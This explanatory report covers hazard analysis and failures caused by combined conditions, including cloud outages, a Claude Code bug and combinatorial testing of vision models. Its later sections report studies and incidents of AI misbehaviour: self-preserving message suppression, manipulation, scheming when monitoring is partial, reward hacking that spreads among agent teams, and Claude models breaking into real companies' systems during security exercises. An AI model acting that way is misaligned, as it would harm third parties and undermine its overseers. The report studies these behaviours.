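Some of this is hard to avoid with a new method, because few other people know it well enough to use it properly. Thomas and colleagues also mention research, independent of the method's developers, that found it can be more effective than traditional methods. And the flaw is real no matter who found it, since anyone can follow the three lists of road closures and confirm that 25th Street stays open on the map.

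Bias is more likely to affect what evaluators leave out. Leveson's summary of the fertilizer study lists many things that HAZOP missed, but it does not list what STPA missed or give the number of STPA warnings that turned out to be unimportant. A method that produces enough warnings will eventually produce a correct one, so independent evaluators should count both the misses and the unimportant warnings.

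### Automating the analysis

Once engineers have listed the hazards, controllers, commands and variables, a program can use Thomas's formal method to generate every combination. The program cannot identify the dangerous combinations, so the engineers have to pick them out from many harmless ones. The open-source tool *XSTAMPP 2.0* generates context tables in this way. It also translates the resulting safety requirements into formal logic so that other programs can check a design against them.

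Language models can attempt the part that requires judgement. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents open-source software that uses a language model to help engineers complete an analysis and track the resulting requirements. A model could fill in thousands of rows that a human team would have to merge or skip, including rows for combinations like the passenger in the doorway of a misaligned train.

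A model's dangerous errors are the hazardous rows it marks as safe, because those combinations drop out of the analysis and nobody has a reason to look at them again. Wrongly marking a row as hazardous only wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time. If 50 of the 1,024 contexts for a single command are hazardous and the model recognizes 95% of them, it still misses two or three dangerous combinations.

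A useful test would resemble the fertilizer study. Evaluators would give the model only the original design documents and check whether it found a flaw that later caused an accident. They would need to avoid famous accidents, because the model's training data may include accounts of them. If it found the flaw in the Therac-25, it might only be repeating the published investigation. Better test cases would be approved designs whose flaws were discovered later and never made public, which companies such as Google could provide from their own records.

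## Why do well-tested online services still fail?

Companies such as Amazon and Google keep spare copies of many parts of their online services and test each change before they release it, but they still have outages that last for hours. Many outages start with a latent fault, a defect that stays harmless until a trigger, such as a surge in traffic or an unusual piece of data, activates it. Another condition then keeps the failure going after the trigger has gone. An outage does more harm the longer it lasts, so the condition that sustains it can matter more than the trigger.

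### Overload that outlasts its trigger

In a metastable failure, a service stays overloaded after whatever overloaded it has stopped. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, drawing on a decade of running very large systems. They found that these failures can happen without a bug or broken hardware, and that the cause is often a feature meant to make the system faster or more reliable. Brooker (2021) objected that the idea is less new than they suggest, because control engineers and health-care researchers already knew of such problems.

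One such feature is the retry. If a request gets no answer in time, the customer's software sends it again, which is sensible when the problem is brief. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, show how it can go wrong:

1. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.
2. Another program interferes with it, and its capacity drops to 600. Requests pile up, and customers' software stops waiting and sends them again.
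3. Every request now arrives twice, which makes 1,400 a second.
4. The interference stops and capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are still arriving. They keep timing out, so the retries continue.

Without retries, a one-minute dip would leave 6,000 requests waiting, and the service would clear them 20 seconds after it recovered.

The normal load matters too. If the overload does not also reduce capacity, a service will always recover once the trigger ends, provided that

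**normal load < normal capacity / maximum amplification**

With one retry, each request arrives at most twice, so the limit here is 500 a second. At 700, the service is vulnerable. Operators accept this because spare capacity is expensive. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can handle. Its answers then time out, so the cache cannot refill.

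Whether a service recovers can depend on other settings. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Customers' software waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server did not recover in the remaining half hour when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for only 35.

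This is probably because a full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear at 10 requests per second, so the senders have given up before their answers arrive. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. An engineer might well have picked the longer queue as the safer option because it turns away fewer requests, and no test at normal load would have shown the difference.

Reducing the load often ends such a failure. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. The server was still overloaded ten minutes after a surge, but it recovered quickly when they limited new requests to 8 a second.

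Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports, identified 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21, and 45% had more than one trigger. Where reports gave a duration, the outages lasted 1.5 to 73.5 hours. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to rely on judgement, and companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents. The survey therefore does not show how common these failures are, but they accounted for at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade.

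Some researchers think the definition is too narrow. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to parts that each recover well alone but disrupt one another when combined. The result can be overload, or a system that swings back and forth, as the number of active servers did at a large gaming company. Their diagnosis also suggests less drastic remedies than turning customers away. In their model of a retry storm, making the software wait longer before each new retry eliminates the failure, and serving original requests before retries can also eliminate it.

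### Amazon's DynamoDB outage, October 2025

At 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, Amazon's database service DynamoDB lost its main internet address in Northern Virginia. Customers and the many Amazon services that depend on DynamoDB could no longer connect to it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how an automatic system erased the address.

A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. Two of them, here called A and B, collided:

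1. Enactor A confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor B started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date.
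4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This emptied the address record and left the system in a state that blocked every later update, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

| Condition | Effect alone | What could have broken the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Enactor A was slow | An update arrives late | Abandoning updates that take too long |
| It checked the plan's age only once | None, if the update is quick | Checking again before each change |
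| Enactor B overtook it | None, this is normal | Letting only one Enactor work at a time |
| The clean-up deleted old plans | None, if no old plan is in use | Refusing to delete a plan in use |

The last column is inferred from the sequence. Amazon said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans, and it switched off the automation worldwide in the meantime. It had used several Enactors to make the system more resilient, but this also made it possible for one Enactor to overwrite another's work.

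Engineers restored the address by 2.25 a.m., which removed the trigger. But customers still could not launch new virtual machines. The system that launches them has to hold a lease on each physical server, and it renews the leases through regular checks that need DynamoDB. Leases had been running out for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them across the whole region. This took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon calls the result "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. At 4.14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting machines to clear the queues. By 5.28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

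New machines then went into service before their network settings reached them, so health checks failed on working equipment. The system removed this equipment, restored it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. The extra work slowed the checks, and an automatic safeguard responded by taking still more capacity out of service. Engineers solved this at 9.36 a.m. by turning the safeguard off. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe these swings, and an analyst looking only for overload could miss how they began.

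### Google Cloud's outage, June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's own report on its outage of 12 June. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorized and within their quotas. (The outage caused by Google's quota rightsizer was a separate case.)

On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code could not handle a blank field, but nothing went wrong during the release because no policy used that part of the code. On 12 June, someone inserted a policy with unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

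| | Ordinary policy | Policy with blank fields |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Normal | Probably normal |
| New code | Normal, for two weeks | **Crashes worldwide** |

Google had introduced the new code gradually while the policies stayed the same, then changed the policies everywhere at once. This was one-factor-at-a-time testing spread over two weeks. If Google had also introduced the policy change one region at a time, the first region would have crashed, but the rest could have kept running.

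Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had switched off the faulty part everywhere. Smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Service Control did not space out its attempts with random, increasing delays. Leaving out these delays does little harm when only a few copies restart. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

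In its report, Google also blames the lack of a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, a trial stage before full release. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google knows this, since the code had run in production for two weeks without showing the fault. His doubt is reasonable, because a flag would have revealed the fault only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while the code was on in just a few places. Code that ignored the blank fields or rejected the policy would have prevented the crash whenever the policy arrived.

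### Claude Code's lost reasoning, March–April 2026

Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, one of which contained a bug that appeared only under a combination of conditions.

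The assistant normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning so it can see why it made each edit. It also uses a cache to make repeated requests cheaper, but the cached material expires after a break. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change for sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then keep the full record again. Instead, the setting that triggered the clearing stayed on, as Mars Polar Lander's touchdown flag had, and the program cleared the record on every turn for the rest of the session.

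**forgetting = bug AND idle for over an hour AND further turns AND NOT suppressed**

The last condition is like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's house fire. An unrelated change to how the program displayed its reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A separate internal experiment with message queues also made it harder to reproduce.

The faulty change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. A test that finishes in a few minutes cannot include an hour's break unless the tester alters the clock. Testing only the first reply after the break would also have missed the fault, because the change was meant to clear the record once. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on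 10 April.

The other changes made the diagnosis harder. On 4 March, Anthropic had reduced the assistant's default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed on 7 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the newer model Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the changes were faulty, so the test did not measure how many false alarms the model would raise in ordinary use.

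### What can removing prompt lines reveal?

The third change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line asking for at most 25 words between actions and 100 in the final answer, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no problem. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company withdrew the new line on 20 April. It concluded that the line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

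Removing lines one at a time works well on some combinations and fails on others. Suppose a prompt contains lines A and B, and a coding test gives these invented scores:

| Lines present | A and B harmful only together | Either line harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| A only | 80 | 77 |
| B only | 80 | 77 |
| Both | 77 | 77 |

In the middle column, removing either line from the full prompt restores the score, so the method identifies both. But it attributes a 3-point loss to each, for a total of 6, when the score fell by only 3. In the right-hand column, removing either line changes nothing, so an engineer could conclude that both are harmless.

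Anthropic would also need to test the new line without the other changes to establish that it was harmful only in combination with them. Its account includes no result for that test. Reverting the line was still sensible, since it was easy to do and the drop appeared with both models.

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of tests. There are 20 ways to remove one line from a 20-line prompt and 190 ways to remove two. Detecting a small effect also takes many tasks. If a model solves 80% of them, distinguishing a drop to 77% from random variation takes about 1,500 tasks for each version of the prompt, although comparing the versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

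### Could simple tests have prevented these outages?

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides some of the best evidence against blaming outages on combinations too complicated to test. The study examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. The failures typically needed an unusual sequence of events, but almost all could be reproduced on three or fewer machines. Of the catastrophic failures, 92% came from code that mishandled an error the software had already detected. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures, even without an understanding of the system's design.

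The two findings are compatible because many different sequences can lead to the same error. A tester can force the error directly and check whether the program handles it, without recreating any of those sequences. Similarly, a beam cut-off could protect Therac-25 patients from more than one software bug. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program, Aspirator, that finds some error-handling mistakes by checking the code against three simple rules.

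Google's June outage fits their argument well. Conditions in software failures are usually counted by taking the program as given, and by that count the crash needed only one condition, a blank field. A test with a blank field could have found the fault before release.

The argument fits the other cases less well. Enactor A received no error when it applied an old plan, and Claude Code received none when it discarded its reasoning. Retries fit even less well, because they are error handling that works as designed. A test with one customer and one lost request would show the software recovering correctly, because the danger appears only when thousands of customers retry together on a busy service.

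### The limits of gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, engineers release a change to a small share of users or regions and watch for trouble before continuing. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, but it does little about a fault whose trigger is absent during the release, which Hochstein compares to a land mine that nobody steps on. Anthropic now plans to use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays in limited use for a while, for changes that might make its models less capable. Google's faulty code had in effect gone through a two-week soak period before it failed.

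Some failures also occur only after a new feature has reached enough customers. Suppose retries are a new feature in the service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If 10% of customers have the feature, retries can raise the load to only 770, and the service recovers from a dip. An overload can sustain itself only once about 43% of customers have the feature. Engineers would therefore see no lasting overload early in the release, even if they caused a dip on purpose.

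Google has decided to roll out data changes gradually, as well as code changes. That would have helped in June, but Hochstein wonders whether it will cause a new kind of outage, in which regions hold inconsistent data.

### Fault injection

Engineers can also deliberately stop a server, delay a message or return an error to see whether the service recovers. This is called fault injection, and it lets them test conditions that rarely occur on their own. But the result depends on the state of the system when the fault occurs.

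Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a small program that slows down when its memory fills. They froze it repeatedly, varying the length of the freeze, the load and the amount of memory. Under a heavy load, even a short freeze could cause a lasting failure. Under a light load, the program mostly recovered unless the freeze was very long. Extra memory helped it survive longer freezes and heavier loads. An engineer who tested the freeze only under a light load could wrongly conclude that the program was safe.

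Testing at a busy hour is more realistic but can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. On a busy day at Twitter, engineers ran a peak-load test on a mature service that had been stress-tested regularly for years. The extra load filled the memory with unfinished jobs. The program then spent so much time managing memory that it finished jobs more slowly, which left even more jobs waiting. Engineers cut the load below its pre-test level, but the service did not recover until they restarted it.

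Hochstein points out that recovery is particularly hard to test because a system seldom runs in that state. Amazon already tested its launch system at large scale, but after the October outage it decided to add tests of the process that restores leases. A useful test would let many leases expire and then bring the database back, since restoring only a few leases would not fill the queue.

A power failure at a Google data centre in the London region on 20 October 2026 shows how maintenance can add a condition that ordinary tests leave out. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the site had two mains feeds, A and B, and a bank of diesel generators. Staff had disconnected feed B to repair problems found in a generator test six days earlier. An underground cable fault then cut feed A. The generators should have started, but their controller measured feed B's voltage on the outside of the open circuit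 breaker, where the cable was still live, so it detected a healthy supply and sent no start signal. A backup controller used the same logic and sensors. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the disruption lasted about six hours.

A test could expose the flaw only by cutting feed A while feed B was live but disconnected. If testers had cut the outside supply to both feeds, the sensors would have registered the loss correctly. Google has since corrected the controller, run generator tests that cut the active feed, and suspended planned maintenance at sites with similar layouts.

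## How do AI models behave when several conditions change together?

After a software outage, engineers can usually read the code and find the faulty rule. A neural network has billions of numerical settings instead of readable rules, so researchers look for dangerous combinations of conditions mainly by experiment. They change an AI model's input, its instructions or the other agents around it, and record what the model does.

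### Blurred photographs and mistyped questions

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much single-change tests miss in models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways: blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. They also altered each question in five ways: typing errors, letters swapped for neighbouring keys, the character mix-ups a text scanner makes, stray spaces or punctuation, and random capitals. Each change had four strengths, giving 20 altered versions of each photograph and 20 of each question. These made 40 single changes and 20 × 20 = 400 joint ones. With the unaltered original, each of 1,500 questions had 441 versions. Four models answered them all, producing about 2.6 million responses.

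In one case, the model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained scanner errors. With both changes it answered "Brown".

To measure the gap, Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes. Here are the results for the two Qwen models:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
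|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed every single-change test | 540 | 658 |
| Joint trials on those questions | 216,000 | 263,200 |
| Joint trials that failed | 1,111 (0.51%) | 1,098 (0.42%) |
| Questions with at least one joint failure | 155 (29%) | 170 (26%) |

The two percentages differ so much because the model had 400 chances to fail each question. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures were clustered, with about seven for each affected question. If they had been spread at random, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one failure. The same number of failures could also have come from as few as three questions.

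The relevant percentage depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks one question under one random pair of changes has about a 0.5% chance of getting a wrong answer. An inspection system that submits the same question every day, with a different camera angle or typing error each time, will eventually encounter many of the combinations, so the 29% figure is a better measure of its risk.

These failures can occur even if blur and typing errors don't affect each other inside the model. Each change might slightly lower the model's score for the correct answer, with only the two together lowering it enough for another answer to score higher. The effects would then add up inside the model, although the pass-or-fail results would show an interaction. Either way, an engineer deciding whether to trust the model can't rely on tests of each change alone.

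### Choosing 25 tests out of 400

Few teams can run 400 joint tests for every question, but combining only the strongest changes misses some failures. This shortcut uses 25 tests, one for each pairing of a photograph change with a question change. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one of the other joint tests on 14% of the questions that had passed all 25, and Qwen3-VL did so on 11%.

A model that passes a test with the strongest version of a change may still fail with a weaker version, because the stronger change does not always include the weaker one. A strong typing change may alter different words from a mild one, and a photograph that gets darker at one strength may get brighter at the next.

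Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found:

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays did better than random tests but worse than the simple rule of starting with the strongest changes. Each joint test in the arrays had four factors: the kind and strength of the photograph change, and the kind and strength of the question change. A pairwise array of 25 tests includes blur with neighbouring-key errors only once, at one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. If the model fails on this pair only at particular strengths of both, the failure depends on all four factors, and a pairwise array may miss it.

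The number of tests needed to cover every pair depends on how the testers define a factor. If they had treated the 20 altered photographs as levels of one factor and the 20 altered questions as levels of another, covering every pair would have taken all 400 tests. A claim to have "tested all pairs" therefore means little without a list of the factors.

The learned order started with the combinations that had most often made other models fail on different photographs. It did especially well when few tests were possible, finding about 70% of the affected questions in ten tests, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. Collecting the failure data from scratch would take more than 300,000 queries, so the learned order makes most sense for a team that has already tested earlier models. A new kind of model might also fail on combinations that rarely made earlier models fail, which the learned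 order would test last.

### How reliable are these failures?

A small language model graded any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer, so some of the failures could be grading mistakes. Wan and Wang re-examined 71 failures, each the only one recorded for its question, and judged 57 (80%) to be valid. They also reran all the Qwen failures and reproduced about 90%, while fewer than 1% of the matched passing trials turned into failures. Errors of this size could lower the 26–29% somewhat but could not account for all of it.

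A bigger limitation is that all four models were small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and had openly available weights, so the results do not show how large the gap is for today's leading models. The measured gap also depends on which changes are in the library. With only three kinds of change to the photograph and three to the question, the affected share of Qwen2.5-VL's questions fell from 29% to an average of 16%.

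Replacing a model can break combinations of conditions that used to work. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions. Qwen3-VL was more accurate overall, but it failed at least one version of 78 of those questions. On 36 of those 78, it passed every test that changed only one condition and failed only when conditions changed together.

### Predicting three changes from two

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to predict the results of larger combinations from smaller ones. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) consider three changes to an image, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths. This gives 216 settings: one with no change, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Their tool tests settings with one or two changes and predicts the results for the rest.

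The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently. Suppose the model classifies 90% of images correctly under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third. It should get 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, right under the first two and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. If the results with two changes differ from these products, a statistical model learns the pattern from the smaller tests. In experiments on five image and language tasks, the tool predicted average accuracy under three or four changes with an error below 7%, using 60–80% fewer runs of the model being tested.

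This method estimates average performance well but is weaker at finding hazards. If a model fails only when three changes coincide, every test with one or two changes will pass, and the method will predict no failures. The ground tests of Mars Polar Lander had the same gap. An average over many images can also hide the few on which the model fails, as the M3-Test results show.

Some researchers instead measure how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests has triggered, much as programmers measure how much of their code has run. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods and lists the relation between this internal coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Until researchers settle it, high internal coverage is poor evidence that the tests have included the dangerous combinations.

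### Twelve factors and unsanctioned behaviour

It is hard to study when a model will do something its users would object to, because such behaviour is rare and depends on the whole situation. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings and collected 628,653 samples. In one setting, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

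The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning they could affect whether the behaviour served a goal. These included a stated goal, a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, a threat to replace the model, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to act independently, irrelevant material and the date. The two groups explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Goals, goal conflicts and direct instructions had the largest effects.

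The 12 factors have about 7.4 million possible settings, far too many to test. To estimate the effects from a sample, the researchers used an additive model:

**log-odds of the behaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂**

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The term *b* is a starting level for each AI model and setting, and each *c* depends on the value of one factor. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds.

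A model that is additive in log-odds can still predict that a combination is much worse than its parts. Suppose the behaviour normally occurs in 1% of trials and each of two factors multiplies the odds by five. Either factor alone raises the rate to about 5%, and both together raise it to about 20%. The two separate increases total less than 8 percentage points, but the joint increase is about 19. Yates's formulas would give a nonzero interaction for these percentages, even though the log-odds model has no interaction term.

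The model does assume that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. If this is wrong, the estimates can mislead. Suppose two factors are harmless separately and dangerous together, and researchers run equal numbers of trials in all four settings:

| | True rate | Rate in the best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1% | 0.04% |
| A only | 1% | 2% |
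| B only | 1% | 2% |
| Both | 50% | 49% |

The fitted rates look quite good, but to produce them the model has to multiply the odds by about 48 for each factor, even though neither has any effect alone. A reader would learn that both factors are dangerous, but not that removing either one is enough to eliminate the added risk.

### Did the study look for interactions?

Järviniemi and colleagues studied combinations of conditions only briefly. An appendix describes an exploratory check of one factor, whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its aim. They tested whether this mattered more when the model had a stated goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or when it had particular instructions about how to reason. They found no significant results and did not investigate interactions further. They reasoned that interactions are harder to estimate than separate effects and likely to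 be smaller, and that many would probably average out across models and settings.

Those are sensible reasons for a study of which factors matter in general. They are less convincing for hazard analysis, because an interaction that averages out across 11 settings may still be dangerous in one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 532 of 8,307 trials, and all 532 occurred in just two of the settings. In one of these, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models practically never failed to send it unless there was a goal conflict. (Many of these cases may be harmless, since the models often asked the user to confirm.)

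When the researchers left out the four settings where the behaviour was most open to dispute, including this one, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable models. So the pooled estimates depend partly on which settings are included. They also depend on the mix of conditions within each setting, because the researchers oversampled conditions they expected to cause trouble. For example, in trials where they varied whether the model had a stated goal, it had one 89% of the time.

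Järviniemi and colleagues ran a few configurations 30 times each to see how much of the behaviour was predictable. A fuller version of their additive model, which included details specific to each setting, explained on average about half of the predictable variation. Interactions between factors may account for some of the rest. Other researchers could look for these interactions, since the factors varied independently and the transcripts are public.

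### Effects that depend on the setting

In an additive log-odds model, an effect can vary in size when measured in percentage points, but it cannot change direction. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted their model separately to each AI model and setting, and some effects changed direction between these fits. Where goals and goal conflicts had a significant effect, they increased the behaviour 92% of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, and human review of its actions was less consistent still. Telling a model that someone will check its work may therefore make it behave better in one setting and worse in another, although some of these reversals may be due to chance.

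The measured effect of adding a condition also depends on the starting rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put AI agents into simulated dilemmas in coding, cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. Half of the actions available followed the rules, and half broke them to help a user or to keep the agent running. Most of the ten models tested misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, and without external feedback the rate rose to 98.7%. When a rate starts above 65%, another condition can add less than 35 percentage points, so even a strong effect can look modest.

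A language model wrote the dilemmas, rewrote them until the conflict was sharp enough, and simulated the consequences of each action. Because the dilemmas were artificial, these high rates are weak evidence of the rates in ordinary use.

Other experiments show that the most important factor can change with the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models on every combination of three factors: how far the instructions allowed manipulation, the incentive to manipulate, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed. The incentive had the largest effect in a bargaining game, while the instructions had the largest effect in a game about sharing resources. When the model had to sell a product, whether the product was defective mattered most, because an honest answer about a defect would lose the sale.

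The ranking of the models also changed between tasks. Across the first five tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, close to zero. The model that manipulated most in debates did so least in sales. Zaman and colleagues used these tasks to predict which factors would matter in a sixth. The prediction held, which is encouraging, but six tasks are too few to establish a general rule. The main results also average each factor's effect over the other two, so they do not show how the three factors interact within a task.

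A safeguard can also affect different models differently. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave agents opportunities to scheme, meaning to pursue a hidden goal while doing an ordinary task. Several closed models (those whose weights are not public) schemed more when told that only their actions would be monitored. The benchmark kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed, so its rates overstate how often models scheme in normal work. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a partial safeguard must do at least some good.

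### One sentence in a team's instructions

Developers often test one agent at a time but deploy several that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how sharing work changes what agents do. The agents had to write programs, but one of the visible tests contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report an impossible task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

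Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to look at. It would be natural to conclude that being in a team causes cheating, but the team instructions also contained an extra sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid separated the two changes:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
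|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 7% | 44% |
| Agent in a team, nothing to copy yet | 6% | 33% |

The rates come from three experiments, so small differences between the cells mean little. But the sentence clearly accounts for the early cheating, and being on a team adds nothing to it.

Teammates influenced whether agents cheated once there was work to copy. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents apparently learned from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating was allowed.

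The effect of a warning depended on how the earlier cheat was labelled. When an honest teammate warned the group about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label and 82% if the record marked it as accepted. Anyone who tested warnings only on unlabelled work would greatly overestimate how well they prevent cheating.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and all used programming problems, usually with a first cheat that Vaid had planted. Other models behaved differently. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Results also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

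### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Teams of AI agents can also do worse than a single agent even when no agent cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. Another task was to build a news recommender, whose safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. In both, the agents had to balance safety against a business goal and could not fully achieve the two together.

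The table shows how the teams' scores differed from those of single agents, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Neither testing the model alone nor testing a team on a different task would have predicted the 59-point drop.

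Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, so teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task.

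Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead who had authority to change any part of the program with a written safety specification from the manager. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the score by an estimated 26 points, the specification alone by 15, and both together by 32, less than the 41-point sum of the separate effects. The combination was still the best choice because it worked more consistently across models.

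The agents in these teams shared a goal, while *Worse Together* (2026) examines agents that serve different users whose requests compete for the same resources. Tests with one agent and one user leave out this competition, as do tests of teams that work towards a single goal.

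## Could hazard analysis have foreseen the 2026 AI agent incidents?

Between January and July 2026, four Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises, and both Irregular and Anthropic believed the test systems were sealed off from the internet. The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers three of the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth in August.

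### The four incidents

| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | How the model explained the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It disabled its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but included in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
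| Internal research model | Its target switched off after 24 hours | A sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company's name |
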